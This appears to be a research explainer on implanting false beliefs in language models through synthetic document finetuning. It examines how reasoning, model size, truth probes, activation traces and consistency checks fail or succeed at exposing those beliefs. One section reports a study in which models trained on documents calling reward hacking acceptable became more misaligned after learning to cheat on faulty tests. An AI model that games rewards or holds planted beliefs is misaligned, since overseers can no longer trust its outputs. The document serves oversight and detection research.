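Llama 3.3 70B, the model in most of these experiments, wasn't specially trained to reason at length before answering. A model that was might notice the conflict on its own. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B on six of their facts: the cake and the "ignore below" comment (egregious), Antarctic bedrock and Roman concrete (subtle), and the Relyvrio and Kansas votes (before-cutoff).

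They lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

| Method | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Thinking steps | They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before the answer |
| Depth of analysis | They asked for increasingly long and rigorous reasoning from first principles |
| Simulated time | They asked the model to think aloud for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day |
| Budget forcing | They fixed the number of reasoning tokens, cutting off longer reasoning and stopping the model from ending early |

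In every case, they also told the model to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was and whether anything contradicted other facts it knew.

None of the methods consistently reduced belief in any of the three classes of implanted fact, including the egregious ones. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help the model choose the true universe context even when it was shown both and asked to decide between them. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because beyond that the model repeated itself until it reached the limit.

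A model can bring up the true fact in its reasoning, as the method is meant to make it do, without changing its answer. In one answer about the cake, which Slocum and colleagues publish with nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the model considered both temperatures and acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, but still settled on the implanted 450°F.

The researchers also looked at which side the model took at the start of its reasoning and which side it ended on. It changed sides in 10% of cases or fewer, in either direction. If b₀ is the share of responses that begin on the side of the false fact, u the share that move from false to true, and v the share that move from true to false, the share that end on the false side is

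b = b₀ − u + v.

Because u and v are both at most 0.1, reasoning can change the belief rate by no more than ten percentage points, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The few changes were mostly towards the truth on egregious facts and mostly towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

Part of the reason may be that a language model chooses each token based on everything before it, including its own earlier sentences. After a paragraph that treats 450°F as correct, a continuation that supports 450°F is more likely than one that rejects it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training gives models little incentive to criticise their deeply held beliefs.

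Research on ordinary factual questions suggests that longer reasoning may not help a model correct a false belief. Atmakuru (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied six open models and found that proposing an answer and then retracting it didn't improve factual recall, although it helps with reasoning problems. A model can often check a mathematical step by calculation, but if it has misremembered who voted for what, more thinking gives it no new evidence. The models even memorised false statements that they had immediately retracted. None of these facts came from SDF, so the comparison is only suggestive.

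On this account, longer reasoning should help most with false facts that the model can test by calculation. Cubic gravity would be a good candidate, since the model could compare the law with the orbits it remembers, but it wasn't among the six facts. The cake and the "ignore below" comment are egregious too, but no calculation would expose them. The result for Qwen3-32B therefore doesn't show whether a reasoning model would catch the falsehood that Llama caught when it criticised a text.

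A tester may do better by restarting the reasoning several times than by extending it once. If 80% of responses begin by supporting the false belief, the rest begin with the truth, and none changes sides, two independent responses will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), while a single response will contain no reversal. This only works if the model sometimes begins with the truth, which would be rare for a fully implanted fact.

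### Would a stronger model see through it?

When Wang and colleagues published their method in April 2025, a commenter doubted that implanted beliefs would last as models became better at examining themselves. He pointed out that models already repeat some false or confused statements from their training, including some about themselves, such as "I don't have any goals". With some guidance, they can come to doubt these statements or overcome them through reflection. A more capable model might do the same with an implanted fact.

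Sam Marks, a co-author, replied that SDF doesn't train the chatbot to parrot the belief. The model trains on text that looks like web pages, outside any conversation, and the chatbot then turns out to hold the belief too. He said the model couldn't tell which of its beliefs were synthetic, even when the researchers disclosed the technique and asked for the truth. He still called the matter an empirical question that could go either way, and the commenter agreed that it was empirical.

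Six months later, Slocum and colleagues provided some evidence with the model-size test mentioned earlier, which covered the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. On open-ended questions, belief was already near its maximum and changed little with size. On two-option questions and in the comparison of the two universe contexts, larger models believed the false facts more strongly. The researchers attribute this to larger models generalising better from a small amount of fine-tuning data. GPT-4.1, the largest model in the most capable family they tried, also showed strong belief after training on synthetic chats.

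Larger models learn the false fact better and also reason about it better, so size alone doesn't make a model more likely to reach the truth. But these tests don't quite address the commenter's concern. Only the comparison of universe contexts requires the model to reason about which version is true, and the researchers didn't report how well criticism or debate works at different model sizes. A larger model could be more convinced of the cubic law when asked about gravity and still be quicker to reject it when asked to find an error.

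They also tested whether knowing about SDF protects a model from it. Before implanting a false fact, they removed references to their test facts from the April 2025 post and trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of it. In a simpler version, they put the post in the system prompt of a model that already had the false belief. Neither method reduced the model's belief in the false fact. A model can evidently know that researchers implant false beliefs without working out which of its own beliefs were implanted.

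The commenter could reply that these experiments didn't test SDF on a model trained to question its own beliefs. Slocum and colleagues accept that developers may train models this way to improve their judgement, and that the results might then change. They also suggest that challenging entrenched factual beliefs may be a skill that ordinary tasks don't reward, in which case stronger models wouldn't necessarily acquire it.

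The evidence comes from a fairly small group of models:

| Challenge or question | Models | What the researchers implanted |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, criticism and debate | Llama 3.3 70B | 24 false facts, one per model |
| Longer reasoning | Qwen3-32B | Six false facts |
| Effect of size | Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, up to 72 billion weights | Six false facts |
| Questions that assume the truth, and push-back from a user | Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on | 25 false facts, one per model |

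The last row comes from Sutradhar and Roger's 2026 experiments. Ordinary SDF models resisted these challenges better than the model that reads its false fact from a tag, and they evidently didn't give up the implanted facts easily even with reasoning switched on. But Qwen3-8B is a small model from 2025, and the push-back was mild. None of these experiments covers the strongest reasoning models of 2026, which can work on a problem for far longer than 1,200 tokens.

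Even a belief that survives every challenge may not have replaced what the model learned before. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training reward) as compatible with good behaviour. The trained model expressed this view much more often than the original model, including under an adversarial prompt, in self-critique and in debate.

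They next trained the model on coding problems with faulty tests, where it could earn the reward by cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to misbehave more broadly. The SDF models became more misaligned than cheating models that had never read the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A sincere belief that cheating was acceptable might have prevented the wider misbehaviour, because a prompt calling it acceptable during training did.

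Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF adds new associations more reliably than it overrides old ones. When their documents linked cheating to particular ethical views that the model hadn't connected with it before, later training did bring out those views. Their main experiment shows that an older association can still affect a model after criticism and debate have failed to reveal it, so a consistency check that relied on those conversations would have missed it. The experiment concerns a value judgement, however, so it doesn't show that the cake model retains the old temperature.

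## Looking for signs of falsehood in the model's activations

A consistency check can't detect an implanted falsehood if the model gives the implanted answer to every question and keeps to it through criticism and debate. A tester with access to the model's internals can still look at its activations. At each layer, Llama 3.3 70B turns every token into a list of 8,192 numbers, and it computes its next word from these lists. If the cake model recommends 450°F but still represents that temperature as false somewhere in those numbers, the tester might detect the falsehood even if the model's answers never contradict each other.

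### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, a tester collects statements and labels each one true or false. The tester then runs every statement through the model, saves the activation h from one layer at the last token, and fits the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Here p is the probability that the statement is true, w holds one weight for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a new statement's activation lies.

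A consistency check compares several answers and needs no labels, whereas a probe judges one statement at a time, but someone must first train it on statements they know to be true or false. The training statements can be about other subjects. An overseer who doesn't know how hot an oven should be could train a probe on statements about companies and plants, then use it on statements about baking the cake. This works only if the same direction in the model's activations separates true statements from false ones on all of these subjects.

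Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probes this way. They built 200 true and false statements from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts descriptions of real things into 14 categories such as company, artist and plant. The model reads a description, such as one of a Colombian airline, and two possible categories, and the researchers fill in either the right or the wrong one as its answer. They took the activations from layer 35 of the edited model, which has 70 billion weights. A probe with 8,192 weights can fit 200 examples without capturing anything general, so they also checked that it worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

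They then applied the probe to 40 two-option questions about each implanted fact. They turned each question into two statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the reference answer. A question counted towards the implanted belief rate only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the reference answer as false. If a coin toss decided each classification, this would happen a quarter of the time.

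In SDF models, the probe mostly gave this inverted result, except for the most egregious facts. Training had moved the implanted fact towards the true statements and the reference fact towards the false ones.

A tester could apply a consistency rule to the probe itself. If exactly one of two answers must be right, their probabilities should add up to one. But probe readings of 0.9 for 450°F and 0.1 for 350°F satisfy that rule even if 450°F is wrong. The readings can be consistent when the model believes a falsehood, just as the model's answers can.

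### Prompted models get the same reading

The probe gave much the same result for models that were given the false fact only in their system prompt. It classified most of their implanted facts as true and the reference facts as false, and the egregious facts were again the main exception.

This makes the standard probe weak evidence of lasting belief, since prompted models often drop the false fact when challenged. If the probe can't distinguish a prompted model from one trained on 40,000 documents, it probably measures something closer to what the model treats as true in the current conversation. It may even measure how well an answer fits the text the model was about to produce.

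*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a paper from January 2026, offers some support for this reading.

In the paper, researchers found a direction in a Gemma model's activations that separates factual answers from non-factual ones, then tracked it through role-play conversations. In one of these, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. For general questions, the factual answers stayed on the factual side throughout. For questions related to the conversation, the factual and non-factual answers switched sides. This happened even though Gemma hadn't written the conversations, which the researchers had fed in as if they had taken place.

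An SDF model has no such text in its context during the test, so its inverted readings must come from the training. They are also evidence against a simple kind of pretence, in which the model says 450°F while its activations still represent that answer as false. Probes can detect this at least sometimes, since some of the models in *Knowingly Wrong* asserted a false fact and still represented the true one. But if the documents had taught a model to play a role whenever someone mentioned baking, its activations might change along with its answers, as they did in the chakra conversation.

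Slocum and colleagues got a clearer difference between the two kinds of model when they put the warning about false training in the system prompt and applied the probe again. The inverted readings became less common in both, but the drop was larger in the prompted models.

The probe was also less reliable outside multiple-choice questions. When the researchers applied it to ordinary chat answers, the implanted facts scored only moderately, but the unedited model's score for the same false facts was high too. The probe may not have generalized to the new format. One of the false chat answers printed in the paper also names the inverse square law but gives the formula for the inverse cube law, so it isn't clear how a probe should classify it.

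### A stricter test with sixty facts

The standard probe shows that implanted facts resemble true statements along one direction, learned from statements about companies and plants. Another direction could still separate implanted facts from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues looked for one by training a probe on implanted falsehoods labelled as false, a method they call adversarial probing.

They first implanted 20 false facts and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 documents for each fact. Because this required 1.6 million documents, or roughly 800 million tokens, they used a smaller model than usual and left out the ordinary web pages. They also chose 20 more facts but wrote no documents about them.

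They then took activations from layer 15 for true and false statements about all 60 facts, and labelled each statement by whether it was really true. They trained a probe on the statements about 59 facts and tested it on the remaining one, then repeated this with a different fact left out each time. The training data for the cubic gravity probe therefore included no statements about gravity, so the probe could succeed only by using something that the other implanted falsehoods shared and true statements lacked.

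These probes classified most of the implanted false facts as false, including facts that had passed the standard probe. But they missed every after-cutoff fact and three of the five before-cutoff facts implanted with SDF. The researchers describe the missed facts as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, meaning that no direction in the activations separates the two. That claim is a little stronger than the result supports, because a probe trained on more facts, or at another layer, might separate them.

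It makes sense that after-cutoff facts would pass, because a probe can only separate true claims from false ones if the model has some means of telling them apart. However, one of the after-cutoff facts the paper lists, the attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened. The list may give the true version by mistake, but if the documents described the real attack, a probe that classified it as true was right.

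The facts that the probe misses are also the ones with few consequences to ask about, so adding a probe to a consistency check would help least where the check is weakest. An overseer looking for ordinary misconceptions would also have difficulty using this kind of probe, because it needs a set of falsehoods that the model is already known to believe.

### Why the test includes implanted true facts

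Without the 20 implanted true facts, a probe could succeed by detecting the training. All the false facts came from synthetic documents that the model had read recently, while the facts in the comparison group came from its original training. A probe that classified everything from synthetic documents as false would look like an excellent detector of falsehood:

| Main claim of the fact | Number of facts | Correct label | Label from a probe that only detects synthetic training |
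|---|---|---|---|
| False and implanted | 20 | False | False |
| True and not implanted | 20 | True | True |
| True and implanted | 20 | True | False |

This probe makes no mistakes on the first two rows. Its flaw shows in the third row, where it gets all 20 facts wrong. When a probe's training data includes implanted true facts, relying on the signs of synthetic training helps it much less. The researchers also checked that their probes classified the implanted true facts correctly.

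They then retrained the probes without the implanted true facts. The new probes flagged more of the before-cutoff facts as false, although two of those facts still often passed as true. The improvement presumably came from traces of the synthetic training, which the probes could now use. Slocum and colleagues think such traces matter even if they don't indicate whether a fact is true, because a very capable model that knew about SDF might notice them in its own activations and start to doubt the facts that carry them.

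Every after-cutoff fact still passed, which is harder to explain. The model learned these facts from the same kind of documents as the others, so a probe that detected only synthetic training should have flagged them too. The probes probably relied on several signals, some of which depended on how implausible the fact was.

The true facts are a good control but not a perfect one. Documents about a false fact may read differently from those about a true fact, because the model that writes them is describing something unlikely given its training. A probe could learn that difference and still pass the test with the implanted true facts.

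### What the successful probe detects

Slocum and colleagues broke down the adversarial probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probe was using. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text.

For this analysis, they trained a probe on all 60 facts by a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones:

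w = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements).

If a feature has direction fᵢ, its score is the dot product w·fᵢ. A positive score means that the feature moves a statement towards "true" on the probe, and a negative score means that it moves the statement towards "false". The researchers read through examples of text for the 20 features with the largest scores in either direction. These are some of them:

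| Text the feature responds to | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 | Toronto is the capital of Canada |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.29 | Nuclear bombs don't exist |
| Hypothetical situations | −0.26 | How much helium would lift an elephant |
| Normal or typical cases | +0.34 | Telling ordinary data records from outliers |
| Labels such as "true" and "false" | +0.33 | A one-word answer to a true-or-false question |
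| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 | A man who prefers to stick to what he knows |

The feature for false geography and history is the kind one would want in a truth probe. The conspiracy theory feature also makes sense, since the claim that Western intelligence services made up the Berlin Wall is a conspiracy theory. But it may respond to the type of claim more than to its truth. A false vote count in Kansas doesn't sound like a conspiracy theory, so this feature would be little help in detecting it.

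The features for normal cases and cautious choices have no obvious connection with truth. Slocum and colleagues suspect that they reflect the language of surprise in the synthetic documents. If thousands of documents present cubic gravity as a startling discovery, the model may learn to represent it as startling. That would help the probe separate it from ordinary facts even if the model fully believed it.

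The hypothetical feature is harder to interpret. The model may represent cubic gravity as it would a "what if" question, which would fall short of belief. But a universe context, like a hypothetical, starts from an odd premise and describes what follows, and the model could have learned that form along with the content.

A tester could try to settle this by rewriting the documents in a flat tone, without the language of surprise, and then training a new model and probe. If the new probe caught fewer false facts, the original one had been relying partly on style. The feature scores alone can't show this, because they measure which features the probe's direction resembles, not which features decided the result for any particular fact. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between implanted and genuine facts doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the implanted ones.

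### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning on a single subject can leave such a strong mark on a model that a tester can find the subject without mentioning it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original activation from the new one at a middle layer and averaged over the texts:

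δ = mean(h after training − h before training).

The average difference, δ, reflected the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. The researchers examined δ in two ways. With a technique called Patchscope, they inserted it into the model's processing of a short prompt and looked at which words the model then assigned high probability. For the cake model, these included "culinary", "masterful" and "scientific". They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it wrote. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

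They tested 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them made with SDF, and gave the readings to GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. With the readings and five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified at least the general subject or behaviour in 91% of cases. Without the readings, it did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

None of this shows that the model has learned anything false. The same method worked on a model that had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers, where Patchscope produced "cat" and "kitty". It also worked on models trained to play a word-guessing game. For the cake model, GPT-5 concluded that the training had involved technical cooking instruction, which would also be true of a model trained on correct recipes.

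The likely cause is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict the documents better by always being slightly prepared for cakes, whatever it is reading. The researchers tested this by removing the change along δ and leaving the rest of the training in place. With P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖², which picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ, they replaced the trained model's activation with

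h* = P·h(before) + (I − P)·h(after).

The models then became worse at predicting the synthetic documents. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that a constant bias toward text about cakes had been making those predictions worse. The Gemma model did not improve on web text, but training had changed its activations so much that replacing almost any part of them made its predictions somewhat worse.

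Mixing in web pages weakened the trace considerably, even at one page for every ten synthetic documents. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could on average name the general subject at best. Slocum and colleagues use the equal mixture for most of their models, but not for the one with 40 implanted facts. Their adversarial probes therefore worked on a model trained without web pages, although its training covered 40 subjects and so was less narrow than usual. This is another reason to include implanted true facts, which should carry similar traces.

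Comparing detection methods on SDF models requires the same control. A method that looks for unusual changes in activations might find every implanted falsehood but miss misconceptions learned in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after broad chat training, and nobody can compare a model with a copy from just before it learned a common myth.

### Reading the word "false" from the middle layers

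Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs that a model was about to think of words such as "false" or "mistaken" while it read or repeated a claim. They expected a model that repeats something it takes to be false to show some scepticism in its activations, even if none appears in the answer. This method doesn't need the labelled statements that truth probes require or the labelled falsehoods that an adversarial probe requires.

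Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates an activation from a middle layer into words. A language model normally chooses words only from its final layer, using a matrix U that turns the activation there into a score for every token. The lens first uses another matrix, Jₗ, to estimate how an activation hₗ at layer l would affect the final layer, and then applies the model's usual last steps:

token scores = U · norm(Jₗhₗ).

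Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before choosing a word. The matrix Jₗ approximates the Jacobian, or derivative, of the final activation with respect to hₗ. Sutradhar and Roger estimated these matrices for Qwen3-8B from 24 short pieces of general reasoning, without using true or false labels.

At each position, they took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted how many belonged to a list of 50 words for falsehood and error. Fifteen of the words were English and 35 Chinese, since Qwen tends to produce both. They averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36 layers. In one test, they put a fact in a tag in the system prompt and took the reading just after the model had read it:

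| Model | Fact in the tag | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| SDF model | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF model | False facts from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Model trained to believe tagged facts | False | 0.013 |
| Model trained to believe tagged facts | True | 0.010 |

In the original model, the lens showed falsity words for false facts and hardly any for true ones, so it picks up something related to truth. In an SDF model, it showed about as few for the implanted fact as it did for a true fact in the original model. The simplest explanation is that training on the documents changed the model's expectations about what is true, so the implanted fact no longer conflicted with them and didn't activate words like "false".

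The reading fell to 0.006 only for the fact in the model's own documents, which helps rule out a general drop in falsity words as the full explanation. The smaller fall for other models' facts, from 0.534 to 0.324, suggests that SDF did make the model less likely to produce falsity words about anything to some extent. This would fit the trouble SDF models have in telling invented things from real ones.

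Familiarity is harder to rule out. The model was trained on 10,000 documents about its implanted fact and none about the others, and a familiar claim may produce fewer falsity words whether or not the model believes it. A useful control would be a model trained on thousands of documents that discuss and reject the claim. If the lens still showed few falsity words, it would be measuring familiarity.

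Sutradhar and Roger also took readings while the models answered questions, with similar results, but these readings are harder to interpret. The original model didn't affirm most of the false facts, so the researchers had it read answers written by the model trained on tagged facts. They did the same with SDF models for facts those models hadn't learned. Some of the falsity words might have appeared because a model was reading another model's writing. The readings in the table avoid this problem because every model had read only the prompt.

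The lens came from the original model, and training might have changed the activations so much that the lens no longer worked. So the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the results stayed the same.

Another check was less reassuring for the model trained on tagged facts. The researchers gave it false statements from an existing dataset, either inside the tag or as plain text in the system prompt. For plain text, the reading was 1.74 in the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 in this model and the version with added reinforcement learning. Inside the tag, the readings for the two trained models fell almost to zero. Training had taught them to accept facts in the tag, but it had also made falsity words much rarer for statements outside it. A low reading from these models is therefore partly a general effect of the training.

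The lens was also poor at predicting which facts a model would defend. The researchers compared the readings for 80 tagged facts with how often the model kept to each fact after two rebuttals. For the model without reinforcement learning, the two were unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect match). With reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to give up the facts that produced more falsity words. Even for that model, arguing would be a better way to test how firmly it held a particular fact.

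## Scoring a consistency check on implanted falsehoods

An overseer who relies on a consistency check needs to know how many false beliefs it would let through. To find out, a tester runs the check on many beliefs already known to be true or false and counts its mistakes. The true beliefs matter because a check that failed every claim would never let a falsehood through and would still be useless. The tester therefore reports two rates:

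miss rate = false beliefs that pass ÷ false beliefs tested

false-alarm rate = true beliefs that fail ÷ true beliefs tested

### Four groups of claims

The test needs four groups of claims:

| Group | Example | Correct result | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted false facts | SDF documents say cakes bake at 450°F | Fail | The miss rate |
| Implanted true facts | SDF documents say Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment | Pass | False alarms that the training causes |
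| Untouched true facts | The model knows from ordinary training that Paris is the capital of France | Pass | False alarms about normal knowledge |
| Isolated errors and shallow edits | A direct edit makes the model say 450°F but leaves its recipes alone | Fail | Whether the check can find easy contradictions |

The tester implants true facts with the same pipeline as the false ones, and could take the true ones from the matched pairs that Sutradhar and Roger collected.

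Direct edits with AlphaEdit can supply part of the last group. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) examines whether such edits change what a model knows or only what it outputs. In one test, the edited model chooses between its original answer, the new answer and "uncertain". A tester could use the same choices to confirm that an edit is shallow.

The rest can come from ordinary mistakes. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) collects wrong answers that models gave with high probability and low semantic entropy, even though they had the knowledge to answer correctly. Asking the same question again would miss these errors, but asking related questions has a fair chance of exposing them.

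The number of facts matters more than the number of questions about each. Slocum and colleagues have only five before-cutoff facts. If a check caught all five, its true miss rate could still be 45%, because a check that missed 45% of such facts would catch five in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With 100 facts and no misses, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 3%. The documents cost about $80 per fact, so 100 facts would cost about $8,000 before any training. Asking more questions about the same five facts would be cheaper, but the answers would all depend on how well the model had learned those five.

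### Keeping the check blind

The tester fixes the passing score before running the check on any implanted falsehood. One way is to run the check on ordinary true facts and choose the score that 90% of them reach. A real overseer could do the same, since someone who can't judge a model's claims about one subject can usually find true facts about another. If the tester tried several passing scores on the implanted facts and published the best result, the check would probably do worse on new facts than the published result suggests.

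The tester also decides in advance how to count refusals, such as those on facts from after the model's training cutoff. If the tester leaves out questions the model declines, a check that compared only two answers could look thorough.

It is harder to keep the check itself from relying on the truth. A check that asks related questions usually needs a second model to write them or compare the answers, and that model's training data also included many recipes. It may report that an answer giving 450°F is inconsistent because the temperature is wrong. To test for this, the tester can write a set of answers that all fit 450°F and give them to the second model. If it reports a contradiction, it is probably judging whether the answers are true instead of whether they agree.

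Deliberately consulting another model creates a related problem. Tan and colleagues improved their detection of self-consistent errors by adding a probe on a different model's activations. They did this because models seldom share such errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

With implanted facts, the overlap should be even smaller, because no other model was trained on the documents. A check that uses a second model would therefore look better on implanted falsehoods than on a common myth that both models learned from the web. It may be a good check, but the tester should score it separately.

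### Why a belief rate is not a miss rate

Even if 90% of an SDF model's answers fit the implanted fact, a consistency check would not necessarily miss the fact 90% of the time.

In most of their tests, Slocum and colleagues gave the grader both the true and false versions of the fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses a similar grader for its false-fact score, which averages three measures of belief. A grader with this information can classify a single answer of 450°F, but a consistency check needs another answer to compare it with.

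Suppose a tester asks the cake model ten questions. The model follows the implanted fact in nine answers but always gives 350°F when asked to write an oven manual. Its belief rate is 90%, yet a check that compares all ten answers will catch the contradiction every time. Suppose another model follows the implanted fact in only six of the ten answers, and the check compares only four of those six. The belief rate is 60%, but the check will miss the falsehood every time.

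The implanted belief rate also excludes ambiguous answers, which a real check would have to pass or fail. It covers only false facts, so it can't show how often the same questions would flag a true one.

### The neighbour-consistency score

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a score that a tester could adapt to consistency checks on implanted falsehoods. They wanted to know whether a model's knowledge of a fact is robust if it always answers a question about that fact correctly.

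Their pilot experiment suggested that it often doesn't. They picked 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Before each question, they added a conversation in which several other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the other agents all named him.

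Xu and colleagues therefore also ask about neighbouring facts. If a model knows who Viana is, it should be able to answer other questions about his career. With m neighbour questions, their neighbour-consistency score is

S = p̂(target) × [p̂₁ × p̂₂ × … × p̂ₘ]^(1/m),

where p̂(target) is the share of correct answers to the main question and p̂₁ to p̂ₘ are the shares of correct answers to the neighbours. The exponent turns the product into a geometric mean, so that a fact with ten neighbours doesn't score lower than one with five just because it has more factors.

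The researchers applied this score to 2,000 questions, 500 each from the natural sciences, arts and culture, the social sciences and sports. The questions had an average of 7.84 neighbours each. Some neighbours are yes-or-no questions about a property of the correct answer or something that follows from it. Others are multiple-choice questions that require the model to tell the correct answer from similar ones. Three experts reviewed the neighbours, and at least two had to approve each one.

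The score did predict which questions the model would keep answering correctly under pressure. In a milder test than the pilot, the researchers took questions that Qwen2.5-32B had answered correctly every time and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. When misleading contributions from other agents came before the question, accuracy was 84% for the high-scoring group and 74% for the low-scoring one.

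Xu and colleagues' score requires an answer key, because they build the neighbours from the correct answer and count correct replies. It therefore measures how robust a model's true knowledge is. An overseer who could calculate the score would already know whether the main answer was right.

The reasoning behind the score also shows what will go wrong without the key. Xu and colleagues assume that a model either has a structured understanding of a fact or has memorised it in isolation. A model that understands the fact should answer nearly all the neighbours correctly, while one that has only memorised it should do little better than guess. For example, if there are eight yes-or-no neighbours and structured understanding gives a 90% chance of answering each correctly, the chance of eight correct answers is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, compared with 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, for guessing. Eight correct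 answers would then favour structured understanding by a factor of about 110.

That is strong evidence that the fact is connected to the model's other knowledge, but a coherent falsehood is too. If a reply now counts as correct when it fits the model's own claim, the same factor of 110 supports the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F.

### True facts that look inconsistent

One published example shows how a consistency check can raise a false alarm. Xu and colleagues asked the model where a certain railway in Waldo County, Maine, began. It always answered Belfast, which is correct, and added that Belfast is in Waldo County. But when they asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no.

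The two answers contradict each other, so the check would be right to report a problem. But the claim under test is true, and the error is in the neighbouring answer. The report counts as a false alarm if the tester scores single claims, but as a success if the tester scores whole sets of answers, since at least one answer in the set is false. The tester has to choose a scoring method before starting, because the choice could change the false-alarm rate a good deal.

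Such errors are probably more common for obscure facts. Facts with high neighbour scores had a median popularity of about 7 on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 for facts with low scores. The untouched true facts should therefore be roughly as obscure as the implanted false ones. If the false facts concern a little-known language such as Jedek and the true ones concern Paris, the check may be detecting obscurity rather than falsehood.

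### Replacing the answer key with the model's own answers

Without a key, the tester can compare the neighbours with whatever the model says about the main question:

1. Ask the main question 30 times and take the most common answer, such as 450°F. Its share of the answers becomes p̂(target).
2. Write neighbour questions and work out how someone who accepted that answer would have to reply.
3. Ask each neighbour question ten times in separate conversations and record the share of replies that match.
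4. Put these shares into the formula and compare the score with the threshold.

The sample sizes are the same as Xu and colleagues', but this test would have to omit some of their quality controls. In their method, one model answers each neighbour question without seeing the expected answer, and another looks it up on the web. They drop questions whose expected answer turns out to be wrong. If the implanted claim is that cakes bake at 450°F, these controls would remove the questions whose expected answers depend on it.

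The neighbours also have to be questions whose answers could contradict the implanted belief. "Do cakes usually contain flour?" has the same answer whether cakes bake at 350°F or 450°F, so it can only raise the score. A tester can identify such questions on practice facts by asking both the SDF model and the unedited one, since a neighbour that both models always answer the same way adds little.

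Xu and colleagues did something similar to prepare misleading material for their pressure tests. They gave the pipeline that writes neighbours a wrong answer, for example Leibniz for a question about Newton, and got true statements about Leibniz. They call this a consistency trap, because the statements agree with one another but concern the wrong man.

Some made-up numbers show how the adapted score would treat a coherent falsehood and a shallow edit. Suppose a model says 450°F in 95% of its answers, and its replies to eight neighbours each match that claim 90% of the time. The score is

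0.95 × (0.9⁸)^(1/8) = 0.855.

After a shallow edit, the model might still say 450°F 95% of the time, but its replies to four of the neighbours might match only 20% of the time. The score is then

0.95 × (0.9⁴ × 0.2⁴)^(1/8) ≈ 0.40.

| Belief | Score with the model's own answers | Score with the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| True and well connected | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| False and coherent | 0.855 | At most 0.05 |
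| False, from a shallow edit | 0.40 | At most 0.05 |

With the answer key, both false beliefs score at most 0.05, because no more than 5% of the answers to the main question are correct and the other factor can't exceed 1. Without the key, a threshold of 0.7 flags the shallow edit but not the coherent falsehood. No threshold can separate the coherent falsehood from the true belief, because they have the same score.

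The averaging can also hide a clear contradiction. If seven neighbours match 90% of the time and one matches only 20% of the time, the score is still 0.71. For the cubic gravity model, that one neighbour might be the length of the Martian year, which alone is enough to show that something is wrong. A tester should record the worst neighbour as well as the score.

At the other extreme, a neighbour that never matches in ten attempts makes the product zero, even if every other neighbour matches perfectly. Ten attempts are too few to tell a share of zero from a share of 5%. A common remedy is to add half a match to the count and one attempt to the total, which would raise a score like the one above from zero to a little under 0.6.

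### What a pass is worth

An overseer wants to know how likely a claim is to be true once it has passed. Let π be the probability that it is true before the check, a the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. Bayes' rule gives

P(true | pass) = π(1 − a) / [π(1 − a) + (1 − π)m].

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured m for coherent falsehoods. They assume that half of the claims are true and that 90% of the true ones pass:

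| Miss rate | Probability that a claim is true after it passes | Probability that a claim is false after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 64% | 83% |
| 80% | 53% | 67% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

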